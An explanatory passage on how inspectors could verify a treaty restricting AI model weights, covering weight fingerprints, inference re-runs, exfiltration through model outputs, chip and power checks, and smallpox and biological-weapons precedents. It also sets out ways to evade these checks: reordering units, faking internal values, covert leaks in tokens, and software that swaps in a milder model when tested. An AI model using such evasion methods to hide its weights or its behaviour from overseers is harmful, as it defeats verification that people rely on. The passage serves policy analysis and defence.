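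A thief won't keep such records, so to identify stolen copies, inspectors need a comparison that still works after small changes to the weights. The agency might keep a secret sample of a million weights from random positions in each declared model. The sample would be two megabytes, a millionth of the model, so a leak would do little harm. Inspectors would compare it with the weights at the same positions in a suspicious file. If the file held an unrelated model, the correlation should be within a few thousandths of zero. If it held a copy that had been rounded or lightly post-trained, the correlation would be close to one. A skilled thief could reorder the model's internal units, which moves the weights around without changing the model's answers, and inspectors would have to undo that first. Heavy retraining could defeat the comparison, and distillation certainly would.

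### Checking declared models

Inspectors would first choose declared files at random and recalculate their fingerprints. They would then load some of the models in a secured facility and repeat the declared capability tests. Baker and colleagues describe a facility that both sides could trust. The inspecting side supplies, guards and operates the chips, while the inspected side controls the room around them and lets out only a small, agreed amount of information. Inspectors should use their own software where they can, because the holder's software might switch to a milder model when it detected a safety question.

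A data centre could pass this check and still run a different model for its real work. To find out, inspectors could re-run a sample of that work:

1. The host records each request, the answer, and the random seed, a number that determines the model's random choices between likely tokens.
2. It sends the agency a fingerprint of each record, so that it can't alter the record later.
3. Inspectors choose some of the fingerprints at random, and the host brings those records to the secured facility.
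4. Inspectors run the declared model on the same requests and compare the results.

Most users' requests never leave the host under this procedure. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the records would add about 0.01 percent or less to the cost of running the model.

If a fraction f of the recorded answers came from another model, a sample of n answers has a 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ chance of including at least one. For a 95 percent chance, inspectors need about 300 answers when f is 1 percent and about 30,000 when f is 0.01 percent.

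They also have to recognise the wrong answer once they have it, which is difficult because the same model rarely gives exactly the same answer twice. Computers round the results of arithmetic, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions, which varies with the type of chip and the number of requests a server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model gave 80 different answers to one request over 1,000 runs, even though it was set to choose the most likely token every time.

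Their own method compares the host's answers with those of the inspector's copy of the model, token by token, using the same random seed. The two agree more than 98 percent of the time. Where they differ, the inspector measures how far the host's token fell short of the one the inspector's copy preferred. Rounding causes a few small gaps, while a different model causes more and larger ones. With 300 tokens of output, a model compressed to four bits per weight scored worse than the original in more than 99.9 percent of comparisons.

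That figure is not a false-alarm rate. An agency that set its alarm to go off for 1 percent of honest samples and checked 10,000 samples a year would have about 100 false alarms to resolve with longer samples. The method is also less sensitive when the host and the inspector use different chips. In one test with different chips, Karvonen and colleagues could still clearly detect large changes, but had trouble detecting a slight change in how randomly the model chose its tokens. Baker and colleagues think exact re-runs are feasible if both sides fix the seed, process requests in the same groups and use whole-number arithmetic. Companies would have to change how they run their services to do this.

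Inspectors who test whether a model matches its declared weights should expect many innocent mismatches. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a test by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers that were statistically incompatible with the original weights. Some probably used compressed copies to save money. Research on these tests usually aims to protect customers, so it treats compression as cheating. *IMMACULATE* (2026), for example, counts an 8-bit copy of a 16-bit model as an attack. A treaty inspector would often want to confirm that a compressed copy derives from a declared model. The inspector could calibrate the test on all the declared versions, although accepting more versions makes other deviations harder to detect.

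Some faster methods compare the model's internal calculations instead of its tokens. Karvonen and colleagues' version can detect 4-bit compression from two tokens. However, an operator could write an answer with a hidden model, then run the text through the declared model to get matching internal values to hand over. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that these methods therefore prove only that the declared model could have processed the answer, not that it wrote it. Mathematical proofs of the whole calculation would avoid re-running it, but they are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that took about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with seven billion weights, so a thousand-token answer would take about a month.

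Re-running also covers only the work that the host recorded. To look for unrecorded work, Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the power the chips use with the power the declared work should need. The comparison is imprecise because chips run at from under 1 percent to about 90 percent of their capacity, depending on the task. If a data centre has 100,000 H100s and the estimate is off by 5 percent, the work of 5,000 chips is unexplained. At 16 chips per copy, those chips could run about 300 hidden copies of the trillion-weight model.

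Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks: security features inside chips, devices that tap the network between chips, power sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The layers are meant to detect violations that use thousands of chips for months. Baker and colleagues expect that power sensors and the three layers that depend on people would probably miss a frontier model running on a small scale.

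Much of this system also doesn't exist yet. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start fairly soon, but Baker and colleagues think that states could probably get around the chip and sensor layers until researchers make substantial progress. If existing chips proved too insecure, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Harack and colleagues judge that states can't verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. Their scheme needs special monitoring hardware in data centres and at least one data centre that all parties have verified. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also expects most methods to need years of research, but it is more optimistic about using on-site inspectors where the technology isn't ready. Nobody can give a realistic error rate for a complete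 system until someone has built one and tested it by attacking it.

### Copies that nobody has declared

The two-terabyte model fits on an ordinary drive, and a ten-gigabit line can carry it in about 27 minutes. The accounts that nuclear inspectors use can't detect copying, because they depend on stolen plutonium being missing from the store, and a copied model is still there. If a site starts the year with one copy, records no removals and ends with one copy, its accounts will balance even when an employee has sent the weights to ten other places.

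Preventing copies of a model's weights from leaving the data centre is important. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using strong security to keep the weights inside, then monitoring the data centre closely. A treaty could cap outgoing traffic, since a site that sends out only text can work with a much slower connection than one that sends model files.

An insider might still hide the weights in the model's ordinary answers. If the model chooses each token from about 130,000 possibilities, a token can carry 17 bits. A service that produces 500 billion tokens a day for 100 million people could in theory leak the whole model in two days. An inspector who re-ran answers with a fixed seed would close most of this channel, and *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* examines this use. If at most 2 percent of tokens may differ from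 the inspector's, and each has only two or three plausible alternatives, a token can carry about 0.17 bits on average. The leak would then take about six months, or under two months for a copy compressed to a quarter of the size.

These precautions don't cover copies that were moved out before the treaty or that a government deliberately keeps elsewhere. Training records can reveal some undeclared models. If the job logs and chip register show a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and no declared model matches it, inspectors can ask what happened to the weights. Every large run should lead to a declared model or a documented deletion, a check that is roughly the closest AI equivalent to a nuclear material balance. But it can't show how many copies of a model exist, and it can't detect a stolen model from the thief's records, because the thief never trained it.

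Inspectors can use a chip register to identify where a hidden copy of a model could run, if running it takes more chips than the register's threshold. Scher and colleagues propose searching for unregistered clusters by combining supply-chain records, data on power use, intelligence and tips from insiders.

Inspectors might also be able to check the memory of a machine they know about. Baker and colleagues suggest sending a cluster enough data to fill its memory and asking for the data back. An eight-chip H100 server has 640 gigabytes of chip memory. If it correctly returns 600 gigabytes of random data, its chips have no room for a 200-gigabyte model at that moment. The model could still be stored on a drive elsewhere. Proof of deletion has the same weakness, because inspectors can watch a state shred a drive but can't confirm that it held the last copy.

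Whistleblowers are more likely to expose a violation when many people know about it. Suppose each person who knows has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. OpenAI credited 287 of its own contributors for GPT-4, and if that many people knew, the chance of at least one report would be about 94 percent. If only five people knew about a stolen copy of a model on one server, the chance would be about 5 percent. It may be lower still, since an intelligence agency would choose people who are unlikely to talk. Baker and colleagues propose that companies regularly send relevant staff to an office guarded by the inspectors. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that their employer couldn't tell who had reported something.

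National intelligence agencies can investigate another state's holdings without its cooperation by intercepting messages, recruiting officials or breaking into the network where a copy of a model is stored. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies. But presenting evidence may reveal how an agency got it, and other states may doubt evidence that they can't examine.

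A challenge inspection needs a place to search, and finding nothing there may be only weak evidence that no copy exists. Suppose other states think there is a 20 percent chance that a government has a hidden copy, and a 5 percent chance that a search would find the copy if it exists. If the search finds nothing, they should lower their estimate only to about 19 percent. MIRI's draft also allows 24 hours' notice, which is long enough to send the model elsewhere more than 50 times.

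A state that wants to hide a model will look for the weakest check. Baker and colleagues point out that a verification system is therefore about as likely to catch a violation as its weakest part is. Even excellent tests of declared models add little confidence that a determined state has no undeclared ones.

### Smallpox as a precedent

Governments already restrict possession of the smallpox virus, which is easy to multiply. Dozens of laboratories held samples in the 1970s. As the disease disappeared, the World Health Organization (WHO) persuaded them to destroy their samples or hand them over. By 1984, only two authorised repositories were left, one in Atlanta and one in Moscow. The Moscow repository later moved to Siberia. WHO teams inspect both, and a WHO committee reviews research with live virus. Other laboratories may hold at most 20 percent of the virus's genome.

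In July 2014, staff clearing out a cold room at the US National Institutes of Health, near Washington, found six forgotten vials of smallpox virus, probably from the 1950s. At least two contained live virus. The government informed the WHO, moved the vials to Atlanta and later destroyed them with WHO observers present. The United States had been one of the two authorised holders of the virus for 30 years, and in that time no inspection had found the vials at this unauthorised site.

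The Soviet Union, the other authorised holder, may have committed a much worse violation. Ken Alibek, a senior official in its biological weapons programme who moved to the United States in 1992, said the programme had produced smallpox by the tonne. If he was right, limiting the virus to two repositories did little to restrain a government that ran one of them.

Even so, nobody is known to have caught smallpox since 1978. The rules probably helped, because each laboratory that gave up its samples was one fewer place where an accident or theft could happen. They were also unusually easy to accept, because hardly anyone earned money from the virus and storing it safely was a burden. Companies would be far less willing to give up their frontier models.

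Scientific knowledge has also weakened the smallpox rules. Scientists published the virus's genome in the 1990s, and in 2017 a Canadian team announced that it had built the related horsepox virus from DNA ordered by mail, for roughly $100,000. Better training methods could similarly weaken a possession limit by letting people recreate a model's abilities without a copy of it.

### Licensed holders and a research exemption

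Two holders would be too few for AI models that millions of people use. A treaty could instead license a few dozen sites worldwide, run by companies or governments. It could set conditions that make the sites easier to check:

- The weights stay encrypted except while registered chips are using them.
- Inspectors can read the meter on the site's outgoing traffic, which has a fixed cap.
- Two people approve every transfer of weights, and a log that the holder can't alter records the fingerprint and destination.
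- The host keeps records for re-running, and its staff visit the inspectors' office.

Baker and colleagues think that chip security features and network taps might eventually confirm that a model stays contained, because only approved chips could decrypt it. This would be one of the few technical checks that also work for small-scale use. It would protect only models locked this way from the start, since any copy that got out earlier would remain readable.

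Some researchers also need direct access to weights, for instance to study how a model hides an ability or whether its safeguards survive further training. The Chemical Weapons Convention limits its research exemption by mass, but an exemption for AI should limit chips, time and purpose instead. An approved project might load one covered model on up to 64 H100-equivalents, in a room with no outside connection, for one year. That could run four copies of the trillion-weight model, plenty for experiments but far too few to serve the public. The agency would keep part of the decryption key and stop supplying it when the project ended.

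A committee should approve each project and publish at least its title and purpose. Defence research is the hardest category to judge, because teams that want to protect power grids and teams that want to attack them may begin with the same experiments. Universities in countries without a licensed site should also be able to apply, because otherwise the exemption would mostly benefit the countries that already have the models.

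### What inspectors can check and what they can't

| Claim | Readiness of the methods |
|---|---|
| The declared file is at the declared site | Ready now, if inspectors may visit |
| A compressed copy comes from the declared original | Works in small trials if the holder records how it made the copy |
| The model gets the declared test scores | Possible now with inspectors present, although the secure hardware needs development |
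| Recorded answers came from the declared model | Works in experiments, but needs record-keeping and a trusted facility |
| A data centre does no large amount of unrecorded work | Needs years of development |
| Weights have not left a licensed site | Guards and traffic caps help now, and stronger hardware needs years |
| The state has no other copy | No known method |

States could agree on a register of declared models now and add stronger checks as they become available, but they would still be unable to verify a complete ban on undeclared copies.

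The Biological Weapons Convention shows what such a ban might achieve. It has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, which Russia's president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged 20 years later. The treaty failed to prevent the most serious violation it could have faced. But governments have since had to hide or deny such programmes, and secrecy makes a programme harder to staff and expand.

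Secrecy would limit the usefulness of an AI model even more, because much of a model's value comes from wide use. A government with an illegal copy couldn't offer it to the public or give it to every ministry, and running it on thousands of chips would risk detection. Most companies would probably obey the ban, since they have auditors, many employees and assets that courts can seize. Cloud hosts would also have a reason to remove copies they recognised.

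States that comply give up a model that a cheating rival may still have, and they can't prove their innocence if accused. How much this matters depends on what a state can do with a single hidden copy. If a state needs thousands of copies to gain a serious advantage, checks on chips would catch most of the violations that matter. If a few copies are enough to break into a rival's military networks, each side would be reckless to rely on the other's promise. Before signing, a government should ask whether it would still want the agreement if every other major power kept a hidden copy.
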